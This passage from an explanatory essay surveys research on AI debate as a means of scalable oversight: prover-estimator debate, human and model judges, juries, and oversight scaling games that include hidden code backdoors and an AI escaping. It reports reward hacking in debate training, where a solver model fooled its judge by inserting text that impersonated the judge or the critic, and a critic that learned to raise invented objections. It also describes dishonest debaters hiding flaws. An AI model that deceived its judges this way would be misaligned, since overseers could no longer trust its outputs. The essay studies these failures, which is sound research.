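They also explained why experts are vulnerable. An expert may be right to be 90% confident in an answer, yet unable to give an argument that a layperson can check at every step. The expert's concepts keep the reasoning short, and without them the argument becomes long enough to hide a flaw. So teaching the judge a concept could make debates shorter and safer, provided that the concept itself is not in dispute.

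Barnes and Christiano had more success against vague language. A dishonest debater could make an ambiguous statement early on and later choose whichever meaning suited it. Their remedy was to save a copy of the debater when it made the statement. The opponent could later question this copy, which did not know which point the debate had moved on to. A rival could similarly ask a saved copy of a teacher whether two generators count as one reserve, and the copy would not know which answer would save the teacher's rule.

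### Estimating where the flaw might be

One way to remove obfuscation is to make the debaters write everything down. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) proves that the side arguing for the correct answer can then expect a higher reward, even when its computing power is limited. But the debaters have to produce the complete argument in a form people can check, which loses most of the efficiency that made debate attractive.

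*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) also narrows the debate to one part of a claim, but changes the opponent's task. One AI, the prover, splits its claim into parts. The other, the estimator, gives a probability that each part is true and describes how those probabilities depend on one another, but doesn't have to identify the false part. The prover picks one part and says whether the estimate is too high or too low. It then splits that part, and the process repeats until a person can settle the part that remains. In the teaching scheme, the teacher would be the prover and the refuter the estimator.

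If the final estimate is $\hat p$, a prover that correctly says it was too low earns $1 - \hat p$, and the estimator loses the same amount. If the claim is false, the prover loses $\hat p$. In earlier rounds, the rules compare the estimate for a claim with the value implied by the estimates for its parts, so an estimator that contradicts itself also loses.

Suppose the teacher divides the pairs of reserves into 100 blocks, one of which contains the bad pair, and neither side knows which. The refuter says that each block is safe with a probability of 99%, and that one of them must be bad. If the teacher picks a block and says that 99% is too low, it earns 0.01 with a probability of 99% and loses 0.99 with a probability of 1%. On average it earns

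$$0.99 \times 0.01 - 0.01 \times 0.99 = 0$$

The teacher gains nothing by hiding the flaw, and the refuter did not have to find it. The teacher's opening reward depends on how closely its claim matches the refuter's first estimate. The teacher misses that reward too, because the refuter put the chance that the whole plan is safe at zero.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove two guarantees. An honest prover earns an average of at least $1/\rho^{d+1}$ if it knows the answer to every part of its argument and the argument is "stable". Here $d$ is the number of levels of splitting and $\rho$ measures how sensitive the argument is to small errors. The other guarantee limits what a dishonest prover can gain. For every prover, there is an estimator that keeps the prover's average earnings to at most

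$$\frac{\Pr[\text{the prover's answer is correct}]}{\rho^{d+1}} + \eta$$

where $\eta$ is a small allowance. The estimator needs more computing power than the prover, by a factor that grows exponentially with the number of parts in each split. A real debate would therefore have to split claims into a few parts at a time, not 100.

Stability is the hard condition to meet. Suppose 20 out of 30 studies find that a drug works. Errors in 5 of those 20, or a quarter of them, would remove the majority, so $\rho$ is 4. If the case for the drug instead required all 20 studies to be right, a single error would defeat it, and $\rho$ would be 20.

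A claim that a rule has no exceptions is of the second kind. To argue that the reserve rule is right on all of 1,024 plans, the teacher could split them into four parts, and keep splitting each part in four, for five rounds. Each split depends on all four parts, so $\rho$ is 4, and training would need around $4^5 = 1,024$ debates to get a useful signal. That is one debate per plan, so the method saves nothing over picking plans at random. If $\rho$ were 2, training would need around 32 debates. Arguments that a rule is right about most plans are more stable, but those claims can still be true when the rule has a subtle error.

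An unstable argument makes the method less useful but not less safe. The estimator can still defeat a false claim, but it can also defeat a true one. The planning office might lose a sound concept because its teacher could not find a stable enough argument for it.

The guarantees also hold only on average across many questions. To show that a suitable estimator exists, the proof describes a procedure that consults the correct answers at every step, so nobody can use the procedure to build one. Whether ordinary training would find such an estimator is an open question. An earlier version of the paper defined stability in a way that made its main theorem wrong, and the July 2026 version corrects the error. The paper recommends experiments but reports none.

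### Experiments from 2022 to 2024

In the first experiments with human judges, hearing both sides did not help. For *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues had people who knew a long text write one argument for the right answer to a question and one for a wrong answer. Judges who had not read the whole text did no better with the arguments than without them. A follow-up, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), added a round of counter-arguments and got the same result.

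Longer debates between people did help. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), by Michael and colleagues, compared debate with consultancy, in which one party argues for an answer unopposed. Judges could not see the text being argued about. They were right 84% of the time after human debates and 74% after human consultancies. Dishonest human consultants fooled them 40% of the time. With AIs arguing instead, the difference disappeared, and judges were right 78% of the time after debates and 80% after consultancies. Judges rated the AIs of 2023 as much worse than people at engaging with what their opponents had said.

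*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan and colleagues, 2024) found that debates between language models also made judges more accurate when a text was hidden from them. In more limited tests on questions without a hidden text, debate was no better than letting the judge answer directly.

*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) tested that difference on a larger scale. The study ran debates on nine sets of questions, including mathematics, logic and science, with weaker language models standing in for human judges. Debate beat consultancy on every set. Judges did clearly better with debate than alone when the debaters could quote from an article that the judge could not see. On the other questions, debate gave a small advantage or none. In the hidden-article tests, debate did no better than giving the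 judge the article.

Much of the benefit in these studies came from delivering evidence. A debater found the relevant passage, software confirmed that the quotation was genuine, and the judge read it. The hospital dispute is similar because the reviewer hasn't read the fuel contract, just as the judges couldn't see the article. A reviewer who has every document and still doesn't see the flaw is closer to the judges in Kenton and colleagues' other tests, who gained little.

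Beating consultancy is also less impressive than it sounds, because in most of these comparisons the researchers assigned the consultant the wrong answer half the time, as *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes. Few real advisers are wrong that often. Kenton and colleagues therefore also let the consultant choose its own answer (open consultancy). The judge then found the consultant equally convincing whether its choice was right or wrong. When a second AI argued for the opposite answer, the judge was a little less likely to accept correct choices and much less likely to accept wrong ones. This comparison is more relevant to a taught concept, since a teacher will normally believe the rule it teaches.

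### When one critique is enough

In the latest of these studies, *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) hid no text from the judge. They gave it the whole problem and a proposed answer, and asked whether the answer was right. A stronger model, the proposer, wrote the answer and argued for it. In the debates, a critic of the same strength as the proposer read the answer, decided whether it agreed and explained why. They compared debate with open consultancy, which used the same proposer but no critic.

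The problems were 976 programming tasks and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2. Each puzzle requires the solver to work out the rule behind some example grids and apply it to a new one. Tests or answer keys determined which answers were correct. One judge, Gemini 3 Flash, could solve only one puzzle in eight by itself.

The researchers scored the judges by macro-F1, which prevents a judge from doing well by approving everything. For each of the two verdicts, "right" and "wrong", they calculated

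$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

For each verdict, $P$ is the share of answers given that verdict for which it was correct, and $R$ is the share of answers that should have received the verdict and did. Macro-F1 is the average of the $F_1$ scores for the two verdicts. A reviewer who clears all 100 plans when 2 of them are bad is 98% accurate, but the reviewer's $F_1$ is 0.99 for sound plans and 0 for bad ones, so the macro-F1 is only about 0.5.

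| Debaters and judge | Task | Gain from debate over consultancy, in points | Correct verdicts in which the judge did its own checking: consultancy, then debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, judged by Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 | 100%, 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, judged by Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 | 88%, 91% |
| Qwen3.5-122B, judged by Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 | 99%, 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B, judged by gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 | 82%, 31% |
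| Qwen3.5-35B, judged by Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 67%, 53% |

Debate helped in the first three pairings, and the small differences in the other two could easily be chance. The gain for the larger Qwen pair fell to 7.3 points when the researchers gave the judge simpler instructions, so the size of the benefit depends partly on the wording of the instructions. In the three pairings where debate helped, the judge approved wrong answers 7 to 10 percentage points less often and rejected right answers about as often as without debate. The critic gave the judge something definite to check, such as an input on which a program fails. Replacing the critic with a second independent consultant did not produce the same gain in the two code pairings where the researchers tried it.

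Elasky and colleagues attribute the split to two conditions. First, the critic must be better at telling right answers from wrong ones than a judge that sees only the answer. In the two unsuccessful pairings, the critic had almost no such advantage. Second, the judge must check what the critic says. The unsuccessful judges checked less once a critic had spoken, and tended to summarise its objection as if it were testimony.

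The critic's first statement produced almost all of the benefit. Removing the later rebuttals made no measurable difference, and in the successful pairings the judge reached the same verdict with or without them 94% to 99% of the time. If this held for taught concepts, the office could pay for one independent critique and skip the debate. But the programs and puzzles may suit short critiques unusually well, because one failing input can be enough to show an error. In the hospital dispute, the refuter's first statement only names the plan, and the decisive clause comes up after the teacher has replied.

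In June 2026 the team added three sets of mathematics problems, which brought the total to eight pairings of models and subjects. Debate beat consultancy in five of them. The new results also cover judges who saw only the proposed answer, with no argument for it.

| Mathematics: debaters and judge | Answer only | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, judged by Qwen3.5-35B | 0.641 | 0.535 | 0.690 |
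| gpt-oss-120B, judged by gpt-oss-20B | 0.750 | 0.682 | 0.746 |
| Qwen3.5-35B, judged by Qwen3-4B | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.575 |

Listening to the proposer made all three judges worse. The gpt-oss pair counts as a success for debate, but its judge did only as well with the critic as it would have done without hearing any arguments. For the larger Qwen pair, debate beat consultancy by 15.5 points but beat judging the bare answer by only 4.9. Debate did better on code and puzzles, where it beat judging the bare answer by 15 to 19 points in the three successful pairings. A planning office should therefore compare debate with a reviewer who judges the concept on their own, as well as with one who has heard only the teacher.

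A judge can score higher on macro-F1 merely by dividing its verdicts more evenly. To check for this, the team also compared plain accuracy, and debate still led by about 8 to 11 points in the three successful pairings on code and puzzles.

A more serious concern is how much the judges relied on the critic. On the code problems, the larger Qwen judge's recall was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when it was wrong. Critics are more likely to be wrong about hard problems, which explains some of the drop. But the researchers suspect that their judges largely accepted what a better-informed critic said without verifying it, even though the transcripts show signs of checking. If so, the judges are useful only when the critic is reliable.

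These critics could agree with the proposer, so they had no reason to make up objections, and most of their mistakes were failures to object. A refuter that earns a bounty only for successful attacks would tend to raise false objections instead. A judge who followed it as closely would uphold many of the 95 false claims along with the 35 true ones. The study didn't test whether training a refuter to win makes that worse, because it used the models as they were.

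Elasky and colleagues warn that five pairings are too few to establish a general law, and that the successful pairings were also the most capable ones. Their two conditions may therefore just be signs of better models. They have not tested subjects where no program can check the answer, and no judge in the study had learned anything from a debater.

### What happens as the gap widens?

A reviewer's skills stay roughly the same from year to year, while the AIs they judge improve. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how quickly this weakens supervision. They paired language models of different strengths in four games between a supervisor (the Guard) and an opponent trying to defeat it (Houdini). In the debate game, the judge was the Guard and the debaters were the Houdinis.

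Each model received an Elo rating for each role, as chess players do. If $E_G$ and $E_H$ are the two ratings, the Guard's chance of winning is

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(E_H - E_G)/400}}$$

Equal ratings give a 50% chance, and a deficit of 400 points gives about 9%. The researchers then plotted these ratings against each model's general ability, measured by its rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare different models' answers.

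Debate had the most favourable results. On a set of questions designed to elicit common misconceptions, more capable judges did better, while more capable debaters were no better at defeating the judges. Two other question sets gave similar results. On a fourth, greater capability hardly helped the judges or the debaters.

Engels and colleagues used these curves to estimate the success of a chain of supervision, in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks the next. The chain succeeds only if every link does, so three links that each succeed 80% of the time, for example, give a chain that succeeds 51% of the time. They calculated the best number of links for a final system 400 points more capable than the first supervisor.

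| Game | What the supervisor must do | Estimated success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Decide which of two debaters is right | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Identify the one deceiver in a group | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a hidden fault in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop a simulated AI from escaping | 9.4% |

The rates fall further for stronger systems. Even at the best rate, supervision fails almost half the time. These rates are extrapolated from lines fitted to data from models released in 2025 or earlier, so the ranking of the games is more informative than the exact percentages. The debate figure also assumes that the debaters actually oppose each other.

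Backdoor Code is the game most like searching for a subtle error in a taught concept. Houdini must alter a program so that it passes its ordinary tests but gives a wrong output on one input Houdini chooses. The Guard then inspects the program without help from a rival. More capable Houdinis won more often, but only because more of their altered programs worked as intended. Among the faults that met the requirements, those made by more capable Houdinis were no harder to spot. Many of the faults would have been obvious to a person, according to the paper, so the results may understate what a capable teacher could hide.

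Together with Elasky and colleagues' results, this suggests that debate works best when the refuter is capable enough to add something the judge would miss, but the judge can still check it. As AIs improve, the first condition becomes easier to meet and the second harder. Reviewers can keep up only by learning more, and in the planning office they learn from the teacher whose concept the refuter is challenging.

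## Can someone who has learned the concept judge an attack on it fairly?

The reviewer who has to rule on the hospital plan has learned the reserve rule and may have used it on dozens of plans. When the refuter objects that both generators depend on one fuel depot, the reviewer may just apply the rule again, strike out one generator, see that the other takes over, and conclude that the refuter is wrong. The reviewer would then be using the rule's verdict, $h(x)$, as an estimate of the true one, $c(x)$, when they were supposed to compare the two. A reviewer who always did this would reject every counterexample.

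A reviewer can avoid this trap by knowing something about the case that did not come from the teacher, such as that a hospital can't run without power. But if the dispute is about whether a plan has enough slack, the taught rule may be the reviewer's only standard for a right answer. A reviewer who has only half understood a sound concept can also make the opposite mistake and drop it at the first confident objection.

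No study has directly tested judges who have just been taught a concept, so the closest evidence comes from people who already held a true or false belief when they heard the arguments.

### Judges who start from a false belief

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues analysed the answers of 507 people in five experiments on ten technical topics, such as nuclear fusion and images of black holes. Each person first chose between a true and a false general statement, for example about whether anyone has built aircraft that can fly faster than sound. They then chose between two narrower statements on the same topic and rated their confidence. In the basic debate experiment, two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued over the narrower statements in three short turns each, and participants read the argument and chose again.

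One pair of narrower statements concerned American policy in the 1970s. The true statement was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights and so constrained an existing market, and the false one was that the government paid for exploratory research and then gave up. The AI defending the false statement argued, "You cannot ban something that doesn't functionally exist." This is a good argument to a judge who believes that no supersonic passenger aircraft has flown, so the opposing AI had to attack that belief. It pointed out that Concorde began commercial service in 1976.

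Among the 92 people in this experiment, the share choosing the true narrower statement rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Among the 80 people in the consultancy group, the share went from 51.3% to 48.8%, although their average confidence rose from 57 to 73 out of 100.

In the debate group, 19 people moved from the wrong answer to the right one and only 4 moved the other way. This imbalance is better evidence for debate than the final score, since 53 correct answers out of 92 could easily be chance. The group started below 50%, so some of its gain could have come from people guessing again, but if everyone had done so, about half of the 38 people who began with the right answer would have switched to the wrong one.

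Judges with a false general belief went from 20.0% correct before the debate to 44.4% after it, so they were still wrong more often than right. Judges with a true general belief went from 61.7% to 70.2%. Neither group's gain is statistically significant by itself. The published percentages imply that 13 of the 36 judges (36%) who had a false general belief and began with the wrong narrower statement changed to the right one. Of the 18 judges who began with the wrong statement despite a true general belief, 6 (33%) did so. In this small sample, judges with a false general belief were more likely to start out wrong, but they weren't noticeably harder to persuade.

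A reviewer in the planning office may be harder to persuade than the people in the experiment, who had an average confidence of only 58 before the debate and no stake in the answer. A reviewer has practised the reserve rule and seen it work, and may have approved plans because of it. The false beliefs in the experiment were also about plain facts, so a single fact such as Concorde's first commercial flight could overturn one. With a rule that is right on 98% of plans, a reviewer can weigh that record against one bad case.

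### Does the correction spread to other cases?

If the refuter convinces a reviewer about the hospital, the reviewer should also stop clearing the waterworks, whose two pumps share one power line. Carro and colleagues tested something similar with another 89 people, who judged a debate on one narrower question and then answered a different question on the same topic. Their accuracy was 58.4%, compared with 50.6% on the question they had answered before the debate.

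The paper describes this as a benefit that transfers, but the result was not statistically significant. The paper also notes that accuracy was almost the same as when judges answered the question under debate, but the uncertainty on that comparison runs from about 15 points in one direction to 13 in the other, so the data are compatible with both full transfer and no transfer.

Judges may also reach the right verdict without seeing what is wrong. A reviewer might reject the hospital plan because the generators are old, then wrongly approve the waterworks. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to detect this. It contains long answers in medicine, mathematics, science, programming and Lojban, an invented language, with experts' notes on most of the errors. A model under test gets one score for deciding whether an answer is flawed and another for identifying the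 same error as the expert. One subset contains arguments that reach the correct verdict on a program for the wrong reason. The researchers tested only AI models, but an office could also ask its human judges to name the faulty step.

How the refuter words the correction probably matters too. Psychologists have long known that a false claim can keep influencing people's reasoning after they accept that it is false, particularly if they have nothing to put in its place. Education researchers use "refutation texts", which state a misconception, explain why it is wrong and give the correct account. A refuter could do the same by naming the hidden premise, that no single mishap takes out two reserves, and supplying the repaired rule. This is another reason to hold back part of the bounty until the refuter submits a working repair.

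### Letting the teacher reply

People often hold strong views about Covid-19. For *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 68 people, half with mainstream views on the disease and half with sceptical ones. The participants judged specific claims that experts had checked against journal articles, such as that homemade cloth masks block less than surgical ones. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, argued both sides of a claim in 448 debates. In another 448 sessions, called consultancies, it argued only one side, chosen at random.

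Accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% with debate and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% with consultancy. Judges with mainstream views finished 15.2 points higher after debate than after consultancy. For sceptical judges the difference was 4.7 points, which was not statistically significant. (A caption in the paper labels it significant, but the text gives $p = 0.2$.)

The study's most useful numbers for a teaching scheme come from judges who heard an AI argue against their existing beliefs. They show what might happen if a refuter could address reviewers with nobody defending the concept. The debate figures below are the published percentages converted into numbers of sessions.

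| What the judge heard | Wrong judges who changed to the right answer | Right judges who changed to the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| One AI arguing against the judge's view | 62 of 83 (75%) | 71 of 140 (51%) |
| Two AIs arguing opposite sides | 74 of 165 (45%) | 43 of 283 (15%) |

An unopposed AI with a false case persuaded half of the judges who had the right answer to change it. Adding an opponent cut that to 15%, but fewer of the judges who had the wrong answer changed their minds. Both rows draw on repeated judgements by the same 68 people, so the percentages are less certain than they would be if each session had a different judge.

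Suppose the planning office's judges behaved the same way and started out trusting every concept. The refuter makes 35 correct claims and 95 false ones. If the teacher can't reply, the judges uphold about 26 of the correct claims and 48 of the false ones. If the teacher can reply, they uphold about 16 correct claims and 14 false ones, so the office loses about ten correct refutations but avoids accepting about 34 false ones.

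These rates also raise the deposit needed to make invented claims unprofitable. With a bounty of 400, the refuter would have to deposit more than 411 if the teacher could not reply and about 72 if it could, compared with 21 when the judge upheld only 5% of baseless claims. Allowing a reply takes few resources, so the office should allow one, but it should also expect its judges to reject many valid attacks.

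### When a failed check raises confidence

Carro's and Rahman's participants already held their beliefs before the studies began. The main experiment in *Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) is closer to what happens when a teacher explains a concept, because participants got an answer from an AI and then tried to check it. In the experiment, 106 freelancers answered 48 two-choice questions on contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and Lojban. For each question, they stated how likely they thought each answer was, read an answer from GPT-4, and spent about 20 minutes researching it online. The researchers told them that the AI was right most of the time but not always.

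The AI was right 75% of the time. Participants scored 74%, so on average they did no better by doing research than they would have by accepting every answer. Half of the participants also received a list of research questions, written by the same AI, to help them check each answer. That half scored 73%. Experts thought that only 39% of the questions on the AI's wrong answers would lead a non-expert towards the right answer.

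The participants' confidence in the AI's answer rose further after they did their own research, even when the answer was wrong, though it rose less in those cases. Their written comments suggest that confidence rose because many had looked for something that contradicted the AI, found nothing, and treated this as confirmation. But this was a weak test. Their chance of finding an error ($s$ in the earlier formula for a surviving concept) was low, so finding none should hardly have changed their minds.

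This is a warning against asking newly trained reviewers to test a concept themselves before they judge an attack on it. If the reviewers look for failures and miss the fuel depot, they may start the hearing more confident in the rule than they were when the lesson ended. The experiment used a model from 2023 and had no rival AI, so it doesn't show how people would respond if someone showed them the contrary evidence.

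A preliminary experiment with 192 participants came a little closer to that. They chatted with an even older model before answering. Those who only chatted scored 69%, significantly worse than the model's own 75%. Those who also read AI-written arguments for both answers scored 73%, not significantly different from the model. Reading both sides may have reduced the loss in accuracy, but it gave no advantage over accepting the model's answers.

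### Style and speaking order

A judge with no attachment to either side can still respond to the wrong features of an argument. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, tested this with detective stories whose culprits are known. Two AIs used the same evidence from the story to accuse different suspects, one of whom was guilty. In most versions, one side also used a style meant to exploit a known weakness in human judgement, such as a preference for longer or more technical-sounding arguments. The researchers assigned this style to the truthful side as often as to the other.

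Each of the 369 participants judged one debate. The styles shifted verdicts towards the side that used them by 8.6 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.9 to 14.2. A side that would normally win half its debates would therefore win about 59%. The estimates for the four styles ranged from 7 to 11 points, but none was statistically significant on its own.

Liu and colleagues tried each styled version of these debates on six AI models and kept it only if it moved at least one model towards the styled side and none away. The same styles would therefore have a smaller effect than the 8.6 points in debates that had not been selected this way. But the selection makes the result more relevant to a refuter with an incentive to win, because such a refuter would also have reason to keep whatever worked.

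About 30% of those who read a styled debate correctly named the side that used a style, and they voted for that side less often than other participants did (48% compared with 63%). Spotting a style may protect a judge, but the researchers asked about bias only after the verdict, so some people may have called a side biased because they had already decided against it.

Speaking order seemed to make a bigger difference. Judges were right 63% of the time when the AI accusing the real culprit spoke first, and 41% when it spoke second. But there were only four stories, and that AI always spoke first in the same two, which may just have been easier. If the effect is real, it would favour the teacher, who has to explain a concept before anyone can attack it. An office could at least let half of its judges hear the refuter's case first at the hearing.

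Participants who explained their verdicts by pointing to physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for those who relied on other things, such as a suspect's motive. The first group may simply have been better detectives, and nobody has tested whether telling judges to look for physical evidence would help. Asking a reviewer which documents their verdict depends on would take little effort, and in the hospital case they should name the two fuel contracts.

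### Judges the teacher never taught

Recchia and colleagues describe the ideal judge as someone who has no prior view and does not know which side the untrusted model favours. The planning office could approximate this by choosing someone who has never taken the teacher's lessons and so has no past approvals to defend. It would give that person the rule, the attack and the reply in writing, without saying which AI wrote what.

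But an untaught judge would also lack the understanding the lessons were supposed to provide. Barnes and Christiano warned that an argument made without the expert's concepts can become long enough to hide a flaw. The judge may follow the hospital dispute easily but get lost in one about a national electricity grid.

The office could instead split the question. A trained reviewer would decide only $h(x)$, what the rule implies for the hospital, which requires a good grasp of the rule. Someone untrained would decide what would happen to the hospital if the depot flooded, which is the basis for $c(x)$ and requires only the contracts and some knowledge of hospitals. Neither would have to use the disputed rule to decide whether the rule is right. This would not work for disputes about definitions, where the facts don't determine a verdict.

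An AI model could also serve as the untaught judge, but results for model judges are inconsistent. Rahman and colleagues found that models told to imitate particular kinds of people judged 78.5% of claims correctly after debates, compared with 70.1% for humans and 69.8% for models without such instructions. In Carro and colleagues' experiments, a debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop could be due to chance. The accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. The larger models already knew most of the answers, so they had less to gain from a debate than a judge facing a new concept would.

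Carro and colleagues also instructed some models to hold the false general belief. Debate then lowered Claude Sonnet 4's score from 13.1% to 8.1% but raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 3.5% to 20.2%. The researchers had told these models to answer from an assigned point of view, but also to change their minds if the arguments were good enough. Some of the failures may therefore reflect role-playing rather than a belief that resists evidence. Debaters can also learn to exploit model judges during training. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* reports that the critic easily swayed a deliberately weakened judge.

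### What a jury can and cannot correct

If one reviewer is unreliable, the office could ask several and take a vote. When each of three judges has an independent probability $p$ of being right, the majority is right with probability

$$3p^2 - 2p^3$$

If three judges err independently and each is right 60% of the time, their majority vote is right about 65% of the time. But if each judge is right less than half the time, voting makes things worse. Judges in the debate experiment who held a false general belief were right 44.4% of the time. At that rate, a jury of three would be right about 42% of the time and a jury of seven about 38%.

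Carro and colleagues simulated juries by sorting 216 of their participants into 72 groups of three who had read the same debate. The groups never met, and the researchers calculated how each would have voted. In the weighted version, the votes of more confident judges counted for more.

| Verdict before and after the debate | Most members began with a true general belief | Most members began with a false general belief | All groups |
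|---|---|---|---|
| Simple majority | 66.7% → 83.3% | 19.4% → 41.7% | 43.1% → 62.5% |
| Weighted by confidence | 72.2% → 86.1% | 19.4% → 44.4% | 45.8% → 65.3% |

Weighted voting gave the highest accuracy of any arrangement for people in the study, but it beat a simple majority by only two of the 72 groups, so the evidence for weighting is weak. Groups in which most members began with a false general belief stayed below 50% accuracy under both methods.

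Weighting votes by confidence works only if confident judges are right more often. Among participants who read a debate and then voted alone or before a group discussion, verdicts held with at least 75 out of 100 confidence were right 74% of the time, compared with 61% for all verdicts. But consultancy raised confidence without improving accuracy, and a lesson from an AI teacher resembles a consultancy. Weighting might therefore favor the reviewers whom the teacher had convinced most.

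Human judges who read a debate and then discussed it in groups for 3 to 10 minutes were no more accurate afterward (63.0% before the discussion, 62.2% after). Panels of identical models did slightly worse after discussion. On three-member panels of identical models, a lone member with the right answer switched to the wrong one 26% of the time, while a lone member with the wrong answer switched to the right one 18% of the time. On panels of different models, these rates were 19% and 26%, and the accuracy of seven-member panels rose from 58.3% to 64.3% after discussion. The mixed panels also had more varied instructions about whom to imitate, so the improvement may not come from using different models.

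In *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols*, Voudouris, Witte and Akata (2026) argue that juries could make judges harder to exploit. According to Carro and colleagues' summary, a diverse jury may protect against systematic errors, but a larger jury does not help when its members share a bias. They also stress worst-case performance, since a dishonest debater can steer towards the claims that judges get wrong. A jury that is right on 65% of ordinary cases may be right on far fewer of those a clever refuter selects.

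In the planning office, everyone who has learned the reserve rule perfectly will clear the hospital if they judge by the rule, so adding more such reviewers won't change the verdict. To get any benefit from a jury, the office would have to include people this teacher hasn't taught, such as a hospital engineer or a fuel buyer.

### Verdicts recorded before the lesson

The office could also ask reviewers to judge a set of cases before they learn the concept and again afterwards. The refuter could then start with the verdicts that the teaching had changed. None of these studies tested this method, although most recorded what judges thought before hearing any arguments.

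Early verdicts are of little use when people know almost nothing about the subject. In the study by Recchia and colleagues, participants were right barely more than half the time before they saw the AI's answer. Reviewers need the lesson because they can't reliably recognise a reserve-dependent plan without it.

Reviewers can judge an attack on the concept more fairly if they have first answered questions that don't use it. Before the teacher says anything about reserves, the office can ask them whether the hospital would have power if the fuel depot flooded, and keep their answers. A reviewer who said no but later wants to clear the plan would then have to explain why their earlier answer was wrong.

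## What happens when the refuter is trained to win?

Most of the AIs that argued before human judges in these experiments were ordinary models following written instructions. A developer who rewards refutations can also train the refuter on that reward. The model writes several attacks on the same concept, the judge scores them, and the training procedure adjusts the model to write more attacks like those that scored best. After many repetitions, the refuter makes whatever arguments its judge tends to accept, even if its instructions say otherwise.

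Training can turn a rare habit into the usual one. Suppose a refuter bluffs in 1% of its attacks, and bluffs win a little more often than honest criticism. If each training step raises the odds of a bluff by 5%, bluffs make up 57% of its attacks after 100 steps and over 99% after 200. A test before training would probably have missed the habit. The same process would strengthen a habit of looking for shared suppliers if that won more often.

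Early training experiments gave mixed results. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), Arnesen, Rein and Michael trained debaters on reading-comprehension questions and found that judges became more accurate, which earlier work of this kind had not convincingly shown. But they told the debaters which answer to defend, and it was wrong half the time, so the experiment couldn't show whether facing a trained opponent makes a model give better answers of its own.

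### Google DeepMind's solver and critic

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* examined that question using mathematics problems similar to those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a school competition. Alice, the solver, and Bob, the critic, were the same Gemini model with different instructions, and each batch of training improved it at both jobs. The judge, a smaller Gemini model that stayed fixed throughout, could solve 66.7% of the test problems by itself. The solver started slightly below that level and soon passed it.

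Alice and Bob each reasoned in private and then wrote a response for the judge, who gave eight separate verdicts. If six favoured Alice, her reward was 0.75 and Bob's was 0.25. The researchers used the correct answers only to measure the results, except in a comparison run that rewarded Alice for being right.

| What determined Alice's reward | Peak accuracy on new problems | Later in training |
|---|---|---|
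| The judge, with no critic | 72.6% | Accuracy fell while the reward kept rising |
| The judge, after reading Bob's critique | 74.7% | Accuracy stayed close to its peak |
| The correct answers | 77.3% | Accuracy levelled off |

Adding Bob, the critic, closed about 45% of the gap between training on the judge's opinion and training on the truth. The gain is only 2 percentage points and comes from four runs with a critic and three without. The paper puts the probability that debate had the higher peak at 99.9%, but says this is overconfident because it treats repeated attempts at the same problem as independent.

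The difference later in training matters more, because an office without the correct answers can't tell when accuracy has peaked and so doesn't know when to stop training.

Without a critic, Alice learned to fool the judge. She began adding remarks to her solutions that were written as if by the judge or by Bob, who wasn't taking part. About 90% of her solutions contained such remarks by the time training was 30% complete, and nearly all did by 60%. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

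The researchers tracked the judge's reliability with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC). If the judge accepts $R_+$ right solutions and $W_+$ wrong ones, and rejects $R_-$ right solutions and $W_-$ wrong ones, then

$$\text{MCC} = \frac{R_+ W_- - R_- W_+}{\sqrt{(R_+ + R_-)(W_+ + W_-)(R_+ + W_+)(R_- + W_-)}}$$

A perfect judge has an MCC of 1, and a judge whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth has an MCC of 0. Suppose that 70 of 100 solutions are right, and a judge accepts 65 of those and 10 of the wrong ones, which gives it an MCC of 0.63. The solver then learns to sound more convincing, and the judge accepts 69 right solutions and 25 wrong ones. The share of solutions it accepts rises from 75% to 94%, but its MCC drops to 0.29. The real judge's MCC declined steadily when Alice had no critic, and held up for much longer when she did.

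### What the critic learned

Bob's default instructions were to act as an "Honest Broker", confirming correct solutions and raising only errors that changed the answer. Early in training he often conceded that Alice was right, but by the end he rarely did. Instructing him instead to make the strongest case against Alice led to the same behaviour.

This happens because the reward rule gives Bob nothing for conceding, but 0.125 for an invented objection that wins over just one verdict in eight. The rule has no penalty, such as a lost deposit, that would make a false objection worse for him than silence.

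Some of Bob's criticism was sound. He pointed out steps Alice had skipped and claims she had not justified, and the judge found this convincing. He also quibbled about the wording of problems, such as whether a number had to be real or could be complex. These quibbles sometimes won a few verdicts, but rarely a majority.

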